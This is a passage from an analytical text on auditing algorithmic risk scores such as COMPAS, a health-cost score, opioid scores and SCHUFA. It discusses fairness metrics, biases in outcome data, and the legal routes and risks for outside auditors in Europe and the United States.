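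Northpointe (now equivant) bases its defence on the score's precision, meaning the share of flagged defendants who reoffend. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of bias, objects that ProPublica's statistics ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending, and argues that the score is equally accurate for both races. Flagged Black and white defendants were about equally likely to reoffend, at 63% and 59%. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) likewise concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. ProPublica replied to the company that the score may serve judges well but looks very different to the defendants it wrongly labels as future criminals.

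Both sides had the arithmetic right. If anything, the calibration figures point slightly in the opposite direction from ProPublica's headline, because Black defendants reoffended a little more often than white defendants in both the flagged and unflagged groups.

ProPublica's data show a clearer calibration failure for sex. Over two years, 47.5% of women with high scores reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men with high scores. A judge who read scores the same way for both sexes would overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe already sold a remedy, a separate version of the score for women, but Broward County was not using it.

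### Why COMPAS could not meet both standards

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a score can't generally satisfy both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's when groups have different *base rates*, the share of each group that reoffends. In these data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

Let p be a group's base rate and v the precision. Let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. Recall is 1 − FNR and specificity is 1 − FPR, so rearranging the precision formula from the NarxCare comparison gives

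FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same v and FNR but different base rates, the formula gives them different false positive rates. In the table below, two groups of 1,000 people differ only in their base rates. In each group, the score flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
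| Do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

Raising group B's false positive rate to 40% would require flagging another 80 of its members who will not reoffend. Only 240 of the group's 480 flagged members would then reoffend, so a flag would mean a 50% risk in group B and a 60% risk in group A.

Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work Chouldechova summarises, proved a similar result for whole scores without any threshold. Suppose a score is a probability and is calibrated, so that 30% of people who score 0.3 reoffend, and so on. A group's average score must then equal its base rate. Let m₁ be the average score of those who reoffend and m₀ the average of those who don't. Then

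p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

With m₁ = 0.6 and m₀ = 0.4, the equation holds for a base rate of 0.5. For a base rate of 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.48, so the equation fails. The only pair of averages that works for two different base rates is m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, where the score predicts perfectly. A calibrated score can therefore give both groups' reoffenders the same average, and both groups' non-reoffenders the same average, only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly.

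These results require some imbalance in COMPAS's errors but don't determine its size. If white defendants had kept their own base rate but matched Black defendants in precision and false negative rate, Chouldechova's formula would give them a false positive rate of 27%. That is 17 points below the Black rate, compared with an actual gap of 21 points. But the formula didn't require COMPAS to miss 48% of white reoffenders and only 28% of Black ones. A county could shrink that difference by setting a lower threshold for white defendants, but it would then treat people with the same score differently.

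An auditor therefore can't infer from unequal error rates that the formula uses race or weighs some feature unfairly, because a calibrated score without these faults would also produce them. The unequal rates can still do harm. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which defendants with high scores get a longer penalty than those with low scores. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high score adds 30 days in jail, the 21-point gap means that Black defendants who would not reoffend spend about 6 more days in jail on average than white defendants who would not reoffend.

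ProPublica also built its file incorrectly, keeping people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had reoffended. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, but it affected precision more, since that depends on the base rate. If the error rates stay as ProPublica reported them, correcting the base rate lowers overall precision from 61% to about 52%. The score would still be about equally precise for both races if the mistake affected them alike, but flagged people would be less likely to reoffend than either side had thought.

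### A score that predicted the wrong thing

A score can also pass an outcome audit because the auditor chose the same outcome as the owner. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for programmes of extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, scores of this type cover about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

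The score predicted the cost of a patient's care about equally well for Black and white patients, so an audit that compared scores with costs would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues also linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients to their medical records. Among patients scoring at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients thus had to be sicker, on average, than white patients to reach the same score.

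| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Annual cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits per year | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits per year | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Average score, as a percentile | 50 | 52 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions, but their care cost only 12% more. They saw doctors less often outside hospital and went to emergency departments more often. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference in spending to unequal access to care. A formula that predicts spending accurately will reproduce that inequality, even if it treats every dollar of past spending alike.

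To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure depends on using chronic conditions to measure need. Doctors can record a condition only if they see the patient, so the count may miss more illness among people with poor access to care. If it does, the real gap would be larger. Laboratory results, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, also indicated that Black patients were in worse health on average, with higher blood sugar and blood pressure.

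A perfect copy of this score would not have revealed the problem, because it contains no information about how ill people are. An auditor could have used it to calculate any patient's score and measure the effect of every insurance claim, and would have found a formula that did what its makers intended. The auditor needed medical records to find the gap, and could explain it only by knowing that the developer had trained the score on costs. The researchers therefore worked with the developer on a version that predicts a combination of future costs and flare-ups of chronic conditions.

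### Two opioid scores and their patients

Wang and colleagues could not match NarxCare's published performance with a copy of its Overdose Risk Score, but other researchers have directly tested another of its scores, the narcotic score. Gerald Cochran of the University of Utah and John Winhusen of the University of Cincinnati led a study, described in CTN Library's *CTN-0093*, that compared this score with the World Health Organization's Alcohol, Smoking and Substance Involvement Screening Test, a standard interview that asks people about their own drug use. The participants were collecting opioid prescriptions at 19 pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana. A summary by NarxCare's owner, Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Supports NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* (2024), reports 1,523 participants, while a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah lists 1,464.

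| | Interview: low risk | Interview: moderate or high risk |
|---|---|---|
| NarxCare: low risk | 37.0% | 13.4% |
| NarxCare: moderate or high risk | 17.2% | 32.3% |

If the interview is correct, the score's false positive rate is 32% (17.2 out of 54.2) and its false negative rate is 29% (13.4 out of 45.7). The score and the interview agreed on 69% of patients, compared with about half expected by chance.

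The researchers give a much higher accuracy of 86.5%, but that figure counts the false positives as correct. They reason that these patients also needed attention, because they reported more disability and worse pain than others. This is generous, because although a patient in severe pain might benefit from talking to the pharmacist, a high opioid risk score could instead lead the pharmacist to refuse the prescription. The patients whom the score missed reported more past overdoses and more use of other drugs, some of which would not appear in prescription records.

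The researchers called the score's accuracy "fair" and said it could serve as a useful first screen, but Bamboo Health summarized this as a finding that NarxCare is "effective". The researchers also chose the thresholds for low, moderate and high risk using the participants' own interviews, so the score might do somewhat worse on new patients.

Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American health systems, calculates its own opioid risk score. *External validation of Epic's risk of opioid abuse and overdose model* (Hooker, Rossom and colleagues, 2026) compared the score with what happened to 704,764 primary care patients over the following year. Of these patients, 2,362 overdosed or were diagnosed with opioid use disorder. The score had flagged only 185 of them, a false negative rate of 92%. It also flagged about 2,480 patients who had neither outcome, so 93% of its flags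 were wrong even though the false positive rate was only 0.35%.

Epic's score is still informative. A flagged patient was about 20 times as likely as the average patient to have an overdose or a diagnosis. The score also ranked a random patient with one of these outcomes above a random patient without one 81.5% of the time, which Hooker and colleagues call excellent. But that ranking is not good enough when only 1 patient in 300 has either outcome.

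Lowering the threshold would catch more events, but most flagged patients would not have one. In a simple model, the scores of patients with and without an event follow two normal curves of equal width. This model reproduces both the 81.5% and the share of patients that Epic's threshold caught, so it is a reasonable guide. It implies that flagging a tenth of all patients would catch about half of the events, but only about one in 60 flagged patients would have an event. A clinic could accept that many false alarms if a flag led to a short conversation, but not if it led to a refusal of pain treatment.

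Part of the problem is the choice of outcome. Hooker told the magazine Filter that combining overdose with diagnosis excludes everyone who already has opioid use disorder, so the score can't predict overdoses among them. According to Filter's *Primary Care "Opioid Risk Scores" Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, Epic trained the score on data from 2015 to 2018, before large changes in the drug supply. Epic designed it so that about one in ten flagged patients would have an event, but in the study one in 14 did. Epic did not comment before the article appeared. Epic's health-system customers could run most of these checks, since they have both the scores and the diagnoses.

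Even an accurate score may not help anyone. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* distinguishes technical validation, which tests the predictions, from clinical validation, which tests whether patients do better when doctors use them. When the paper appeared in 2023, nobody had clinically validated NarxCare's overdose score. The US Department of Veterans Affairs had clinically validated its own opioid score, STORM, through randomised evaluations of programmes that used it. STORM's developers had also checked its predictions on more than 1.1 million veterans and found them worse for older, female and non-white veterans.

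### When outcome data mislead

Outcome records cover only the people who had a chance to succeed or fail. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and Bao and colleagues note the same problem with defendants whom judges detain.

Suppose 200 people in each of two groups have high scores, and 120 in each group would reoffend if released. Judges release everyone in the first group, so its recorded reoffending rate is 60%. In the second group, judges detain the 100 people who worry them most, 70 of whom would have reoffended. Of the 100 they release, 50 reoffend, so the recorded rate is 50%. An auditor who relied on the recorded rates would conclude that the score overstates the second group's risk, although it is equally accurate for both groups. A careful auditor would report a range for the second group, from 25% if none of the detained people would have reoffended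 to 75% if all of them would have.

The pharmacy study has a similar gap. All its participants had come to collect an opioid prescription, so it provides little evidence about patients whose doctors had already turned them away, perhaps because of a high score.

Acting on a score can also change the outcome. If a high score leads a doctor to prescribe an overdose antidote and the patient survives, an auditor who counts deaths will record a false positive. The Incidental Economist's *VHA's Risk Prediction Model* describes a study of STORM that found different outcomes by race and ethnicity but could not account for what doctors did after seeing the scores. A score can also look more accurate if doctors examine high-scoring patients more closely and so diagnose more of them.

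Uneven policing can also bias the records, and may have biased Tan and colleagues' outcome data. Suppose a score flags 100 people in each of two groups, and 60 in each group go on to commit a crime. If police arrest three-quarters of the offenders in the first group and half of those in the second, they will record 45 reoffenders in the first and 30 in the second. The score will then seem to exaggerate the risk of the less heavily policed group. In the COMPAS dispute, the 63% and 59% in ProPublica's table would reflect equal reoffending if police were only 6 or 7% more likely to catch a Black reoffender than a white one.

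Auditors sometimes try to avoid this problem by counting only violent crime, because they expect police to respond to it more evenly. Bao and colleagues cite research that found racial differences in arrest rates for violent crime too. They also report that researchers in other fields ask people directly about their offences, which gives a fuller count than arrests alone. Self-reports also contain errors, but these are at least partly independent of where police patrol.

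Comparing group averages can mislead even when the records are perfect. Suppose an agency knows everyone's true risk and flags anyone above 50%. The two groups below have 400 people each and the same base rate, but their risks are spread differently.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People below the threshold | 200 at 20% risk | 250 at 10% risk |
| People above the threshold | 200 at 60% risk | 150 at 90% risk |
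| Total who reoffend | 160 | 160 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 80 | 15 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 6% |
| Precision | 60% | 90% |

The agency treats everyone with the same risk alike, yet both measures differ sharply between the groups. Many members of group 1 are just above the threshold, which raises the group's false positive rate, so an auditor who saw only the false positive rates would suspect bias against it. The auditor can avoid this mistake by comparing people at the same score, especially near the threshold, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

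Enrolment figures can mislead in the same way. The score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied selected too few Black patients for how ill they were. But Black patients made up about 12% of the patients in the study and 18% of those in the care programme, so an auditor who compared only those percentages might have concluded that the score favoured them.

Finally, fair scores can lead to unfair decisions. Bao and colleagues cite studies suggesting that judges depart from a score's recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones. An audit of scores alone can't detect this, so an auditor studying how courts treat people also needs records of judges' decisions.

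### Choosing between a copy and an outcome audit

| | Replication audit | Outcome audit |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Features or a published formula, plus real scores to measure fidelity | Real scores or decisions, later outcomes and group labels |
| Claims it can support | How the score responds to a feature | How often the score is wrong, and for whom |
| Typical errors | Blaming one feature for the effect of a missing one; trusting one of several copies that fit | Ignoring people whose outcomes nobody saw; treating arrests or costs as crime or illness |
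| Remedies it suggests | Remove or reweight a feature; correct a coding error or a misleading manual | Move the threshold; train on a different outcome; recalibrate for a group; stop using the score |

Whether to rebuild a score or test it against outcomes depends on the complaint. Eric Loomis wanted to know how his 12 earlier arrests had affected his score. An auditor could work that out from a faithful copy of the score that had all the inputs, but not from a table of error rates. A woman in Broward County with a high score had a different complaint, that women reoffended less often than men with the same score. An auditor can establish that from court records, but not from even a perfect copy of the score.

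Outcome audits also work where copying has failed. Tan and colleagues' best copy of COMPAS was off by about two points, but ProPublica didn't need a copy to calculate false positive rates. Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild NarxCare's overdose score and failed, so their work doesn't show what goes into it. Anyone who could match the real scores to death certificates could still find out how well they predict overdoses.

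When both kinds of data are available, it makes sense to start with outcomes. An auditor who knows that a score fails a particular group can then use a copy to look for the feature responsible, instead of checking every feature. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the racial gap to the use of costs because they had the score's inputs, its outputs and the patients' medical records. They got this data by working with a hospital that used the software, which people outside the institution can rarely do.

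## What law lets outsiders obtain, and how courts treat replication

Auditors without a partner inside an organisation depend on the law for most of their data. Public records laws cover government bodies, such as the Broward County sheriff's office, but mostly leave out private companies. Europeans can instead use their right to a copy of their own personal data. In 2018 two German groups tried to use that right to audit SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau.

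SCHUFA tells banks and shops how likely a person is to pay. In outline, it compares the data it holds on someone with groups of people who had similar data in the past, and calculates a separate probability for each purpose (Rijo 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*).

### Three thousand donated credit files

The Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, launched OpenSCHUFA to reverse-engineer SCHUFA's credit scores. They asked people to request their free credit record, wait some weeks for it to arrive by post, and upload it with some demographic information (AlgorithmWatch, *OpenSCHUFA*). In ten months, people sent SCHUFA more than 30,000 requests and donated more than 3,000 files to the project (Open Knowledge Foundation, 2018). Data journalists at Spiegel Online and the broadcaster Bayerischer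 Rundfunk analysed about 2,000 of these files (AlgorithmWatch, *SCHUFA, a black box*).

The journalists found people with poor scores whose files contained no missed payments or other negative entries. They also found that SCHUFA was supplying older and newer versions of its scores at the same time, and that these could differ for the same person. Both findings came from the real scores, so the journalists did not need a copy of the formula.

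Nobody recovered the formula itself, mainly because outsiders did not know how SCHUFA turned its stored records into features or how it combined those features. The number of files was a smaller obstacle, since 2,000 complete files would in principle be enough to work out a plain weighted sum of a hundred features. Blasek (2025), in slides for a law conference, counts more than 250 criteria behind six scores for different industries.

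The timing of the data was probably a problem too. SCHUFA's letters, at least those from 2023, listed the data it then held alongside scores it had sent to companies over the previous twelve months, so an older score could have been based on records that had since changed.

People who join a campaign about credit scoring are also unlikely to be typical. This would not distort the weights in a copy that had every input and the right mathematical form. But if 1% of donors had been insolvent, the auditors would have had only 20 people from whom to learn how insolvency affects a score. They also can't tell from the files how many Germans have a poor score without a negative entry. Even getting the data into a usable form was hard. A master's thesis project, waackph's *Case study about the influence of social dimensions on solvency scores*, relied on tables that the journalists had spent a long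 time extracting from the reports.

SCHUFA opposed the project, arguing in a statement printed by bank und markt (2018) that disclosing the formula would encourage abuse and fraud. The argument has some force for features that applicants can easily change, such as how many credit cards they hold, but none for age, which they cannot change.

### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA usually told people who had been refused credit that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. This mattered because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. It makes exceptions for consent, for contracts that require such decisions, and for national laws that allow them. It also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

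Case C-634/21 arose after a bank refused someone a loan. SCHUFA gave the applicant their score and a general outline of its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to enter, continue or end a contract.

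Slides by the law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2024) summarise the Court's reasons. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, companies could avoid the rules by splitting the work between a bureau and a bank. The applicant would then be unable to get an explanation, because the bureau would not owe one and the bank would not know the formula.

The Court said more about the explanation itself in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a list of every calculation step would not be enough, because few people could follow it, though an auditor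 would usually prefer the formula.

The Court added that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different data. Such an answer, for example that one loan fewer would have raised the score by two points, gives an auditor about as much information as one query to the real system. If the bureau claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

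### The German judgments of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four nearly identical cases against SCHUFA, numbered I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the first. A man had received a letter from SCHUFA listing the scores it had sent to companies over the previous year, with a rating between "++" and "−−" for each type of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history. In scores requested by one bank, his probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why.

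The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that most strongly influenced a claimant's score, and to explain the score's *Aussagekraft*, roughly how informative it is to a lender. SCHUFA won its appeals in all four cases, so the Dresden court must hear them again.

SCHUFA won mainly because the Dresden court had considered it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed anyone. The federal judges held that a person has a right to an explanation only if a company relied heavily on the score when deciding about a contract with that person. They also found "most strongly" and "Aussagekraft" too vague for a court order. Blasek's slides list very similar wording among the transparency duties in an earlier draft of a German scoring law, so legislation could have the same problem.

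The judges did, however, make harm much easier to prove. A claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or one affiliated with it, made an unfavourable decision around the same time. The court then presumes that the score led to the decision, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on the link. Pfitzer reports that six higher regional courts had demanded more from claimants. A lower court had already gone further in claimants' favour in April 2025, when the judges in LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) presumed that a company relies on a score if it pays for the bureau's services.

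The table gives the federal judges' position on what SCHUFA owes a claimant who has met this test.

| Information | Must SCHUFA provide it? |
|---|---|
| The criteria behind each "++" or "−−" rating | Yes |
| How it weighs the types of data against each other | Yes |
| The reason for obvious oddities, such as widely differing scores | Yes |
| The mathematical formula, or every step of the calculation | No |
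| Evidence that the scoring model is scientifically sound | No, the GDPR's right of access does not extend this far |
| An explanation of the "base score" it calculates for consumers | Probably not, if it never sends that score to companies |

SCHUFA had also argued that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm. The judges rejected this as a blanket defence and said that even a real trade secret is not absolutely protected. This differs considerably from the same court's 2014 ruling, which allowed SCHUFA to keep both its formula and its weights secret.

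Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"), welcomes the easier proof but calls the judgments a dangerous turn. He objects that people can't find out how the score works until they have been refused a loan or a flat, which is a good objection. The European Data Protection Board had taken the wider view that people can ask about the logic of any profiling, although Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer note that lawyers dispute this.

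The judgments leave the ordinary right to one's data intact, so another project like OpenSCHUFA would still be possible. Donors could now submit SCHUFA's explanations along with their files, which donors in 2018 could not. But only people with an unfavourable decision could get an explanation, and most would presumably have low scores. An auditor would therefore learn a good deal about how SCHUFA treats people near or below lenders' thresholds, but little about what produces a high score.

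### The new score and what it leaves out

SCHUFA has since replaced the score that these cases concern. Hartmann (2026), in *Schufa*, dates the new system to March 2026, and Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, reports that it uses 12 criteria instead of about 100. Each criterion earns points, and the total lies between 100 and 999.

Anyone with their own data and the list of points can therefore add up their score, look for a wrong entry, and work out how much correcting it would help. An auditor does not need to reconstruct this score, but would still need repayment records to audit outcomes.

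An investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, described by Hesse, found that SCHUFA has other models alongside the new score, including a separate score for mortgages. Companies can also get additional credit data on request, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). SCHUFA rejects the charge that it lacks transparency, but a mortgage applicant who adds up all 12 criteria correctly may still not know the score the bank sees.

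A new provision on scoring, § 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026. In the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), the country's data protection authorities read it as an exception to the GDPR's ban on automated decisions. The provision does not by itself permit a company to process personal data. Even when a score falls outside the ban, the authorities expect companies to take account of the provision's lists of criteria.

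Lists of forbidden features could help auditors, because testing whether a score uses one of them is easier than recovering all the score's weights. A February 2026 draft banned the use of address and account data without exception. The industry association Bitkom (2026) objected that this would endanger established fraud-prevention methods.

### What Uber drivers got from their data requests

The same right of access has produced much better data from Uber. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Oxford researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes data requests on drivers' behalf. 258 British drivers volunteered records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, about 35 of them tables that software can read, and it supplied a guide to their contents. The researchers still had to clean and join the tables,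 and they checked with drivers and organisers what the fields meant.

The records let the researchers calculate how each fare was split between Uber and the driver. Drivers can't work this out in the app because it doesn't show what the passenger paid. Uber used to take a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In London in early 2023, it introduced *dynamic pricing*, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

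In the year after the change, Uber's median share of the fare rose, and on some trips Uber took as much as half. Passengers paid more, while drivers' average hourly pay fell in real terms, though a few drivers earned more. Drivers also spent more of their time waiting unpaid for jobs. An Uber spokesman had earlier dismissed press reports of very high shares, saying that they disappear when averaged over a week and that Uber's share had been stable for years. The drivers' records are good evidence against the claim that Uber's share was stable, at least for these drivers.

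The researchers compared what happened before and after the change rather than rebuilding Uber's pricing formula, which uses factors the company has not disclosed. That comparison can't fully separate the effects of dynamic pricing from those of other changes in the same period, such as the number of drivers competing for trips, and the drivers who volunteered may not be typical. The researchers also found that drivers could no longer predict the pay for a trip from similar trips made before the change. An auditor's model of the old prices would therefore have become much less accurate in 2023.

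### The whole model from Rotterdam

Reporters got much more than this from the Dutch city of Rotterdam, which had used a model to score welfare recipients for the risk of fraud. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, sent more than a hundred records requests to authorities in eight European countries. The reporters describe the process in the Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023).

Rotterdam first released its source code and technical documents, but the reporters noticed that the file containing the model's hundreds of decision trees was missing. Without it, nobody could calculate a score. The city refused to release the file, arguing that people could use it to cheat, much as SCHUFA had argued about its formula. The reporters answered that people can't change, or can hardly change, most of the features, of which age was the most influential.

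During the dispute the city offered synthetic records that the reporters could have used to train a similar model. Such records did badly in simulated audits by Zaccour and colleagues, so accepting would have been risky. The city also discussed letting the reporters run tests on the real data on an isolated computer and take away only totals, but it backed out of each deal. It finally agreed to hand over the model shortly after a hearing before an independent appeals committee in September 2022. It also sent the reporters a file of summary statistics for each variable, and by mistake included the entire training dataset in the file's code.

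The reporters had the model itself, so they could score any hypothetical person without worrying about whether a replica was accurate. Changing one feature at a time was simple but not enough, because each feature's effect in the model's decision trees depended on the others. The reporters therefore built realistic profiles from interviews with people on welfare, and found that single mothers with a migration background got especially high scores. They also asked recipients to request their own scores from the city, which helped establish whether the model had selected a particular person for investigation.

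Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021. The city called the findings "pertinent, instructive and partly recognizable" and said other governments should know about the risks.

### Two American courts

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR's right of access. People there who challenge a government's use of a secret score have often relied on *due process*, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedures before the state takes someone's liberty or property.

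*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) concerned EVAAS, a score the software company SAS produces to estimate how much a teacher has raised pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers for low scores. SAS kept its equations and code secret. The district did not check the results and conceded that teachers could not verify or replicate their own scores. Correcting an error in one teacher's score would have required rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could have changed other teachers' scores.

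A federal magistrate judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, and allowed their due process claim to go to trial. He rejected their other constitutional claims, including the argument that using the scores was irrational.

The teachers did not have to prove that any score was wrong, because the judge's concern was that they had no way to check. He therefore did not need to decide whether the owner or the auditor had made a mistake, which a failed replication usually leaves open. He also did not order SAS to reveal anything, because he thought the right remedy for such a policy was to overturn it and leave the trade secrets alone. The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores for as long as the teachers could not verify them.

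A year earlier, however, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had held that a trial judge did not violate Eric Loomis's right to due process by citing his COMPAS scores at sentencing, partly because Loomis could check the answers behind the scores and the judge had given other reasons for the sentence.

The Wisconsin court did set conditions. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must warn judges that:

- the company keeps the weights secret
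- no study had validated the scores on Wisconsin's own population
- some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk
- the tool needs constant monitoring and updating as populations change
- its makers did not develop it for sentencing

Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain which other factors support the sentence, but these rules do not let a defendant check the calculation.

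The two courts reached different conclusions largely because the scores played different roles. In Houston a low score could cost a teacher a job, while in Wisconsin the score was officially one consideration among several. This distinction is weaker in practice, since a high score may influence a judge who honestly believes the other reasons were sufficient. The Wisconsin decision also carries more legal weight. It binds that state's courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to review it in 2017. The Houston decision came from a single trial court before trial, so other courts do not have to follow it.

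### Legal risks to auditors

Auditors who collect data without permission can end up in court. Consumer Reports' *New Paper* describes the legal risks in the United States for four kinds of audit: examining source code, collecting data from volunteers, using software to extract data from a website (*scraping*), and using fake accounts (*sock puppet* audits). Auditors may face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, or for breaching a website's terms of service or infringing copyright. Consumer Reports argues that fear of such claims has kept some researchers from attempting audits.

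The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, has become less of a threat to auditors. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that researchers would not commit a crime under the act by using fake accounts to test job websites for discrimination, even if this broke the sites' terms of service. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people do not violate the act merely by misusing data they are entitled to see. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that scraping public web pages probably does not violate it either. None of these rulings protects an auditor who gets around a password.

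Breach of contract remains a serious risk. Later in 2022 a trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. American copyright law also restricts breaking digital locks on software. The law exempts security research, but in 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend a similar exemption for research into bias in generative AI.

European auditors face pressure too. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch ended a project in which volunteers donated data from their Instagram feeds, after what it described as a threat from Facebook. The EU's Digital Services Act has since given researchers some rights to data from very large online platforms and search engines, but not from credit bureaus, insurers or courts.

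Building a copy is generally less risky than collecting data without permission. American trade secret law does not treat reverse engineering as improper. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive lets people study and test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a legal duty not to. It is less clear whether a score that only lenders can buy counts as such a product.

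Auditors who hold records about individuals must also follow data protection law. The Uber researchers had the volunteers' agreement, removed names and email addresses, and replaced driver numbers with codes. The reporters in Rotterdam were in a more delicate position because the city had mistakenly sent them training data about welfare recipients who had never agreed to share it.
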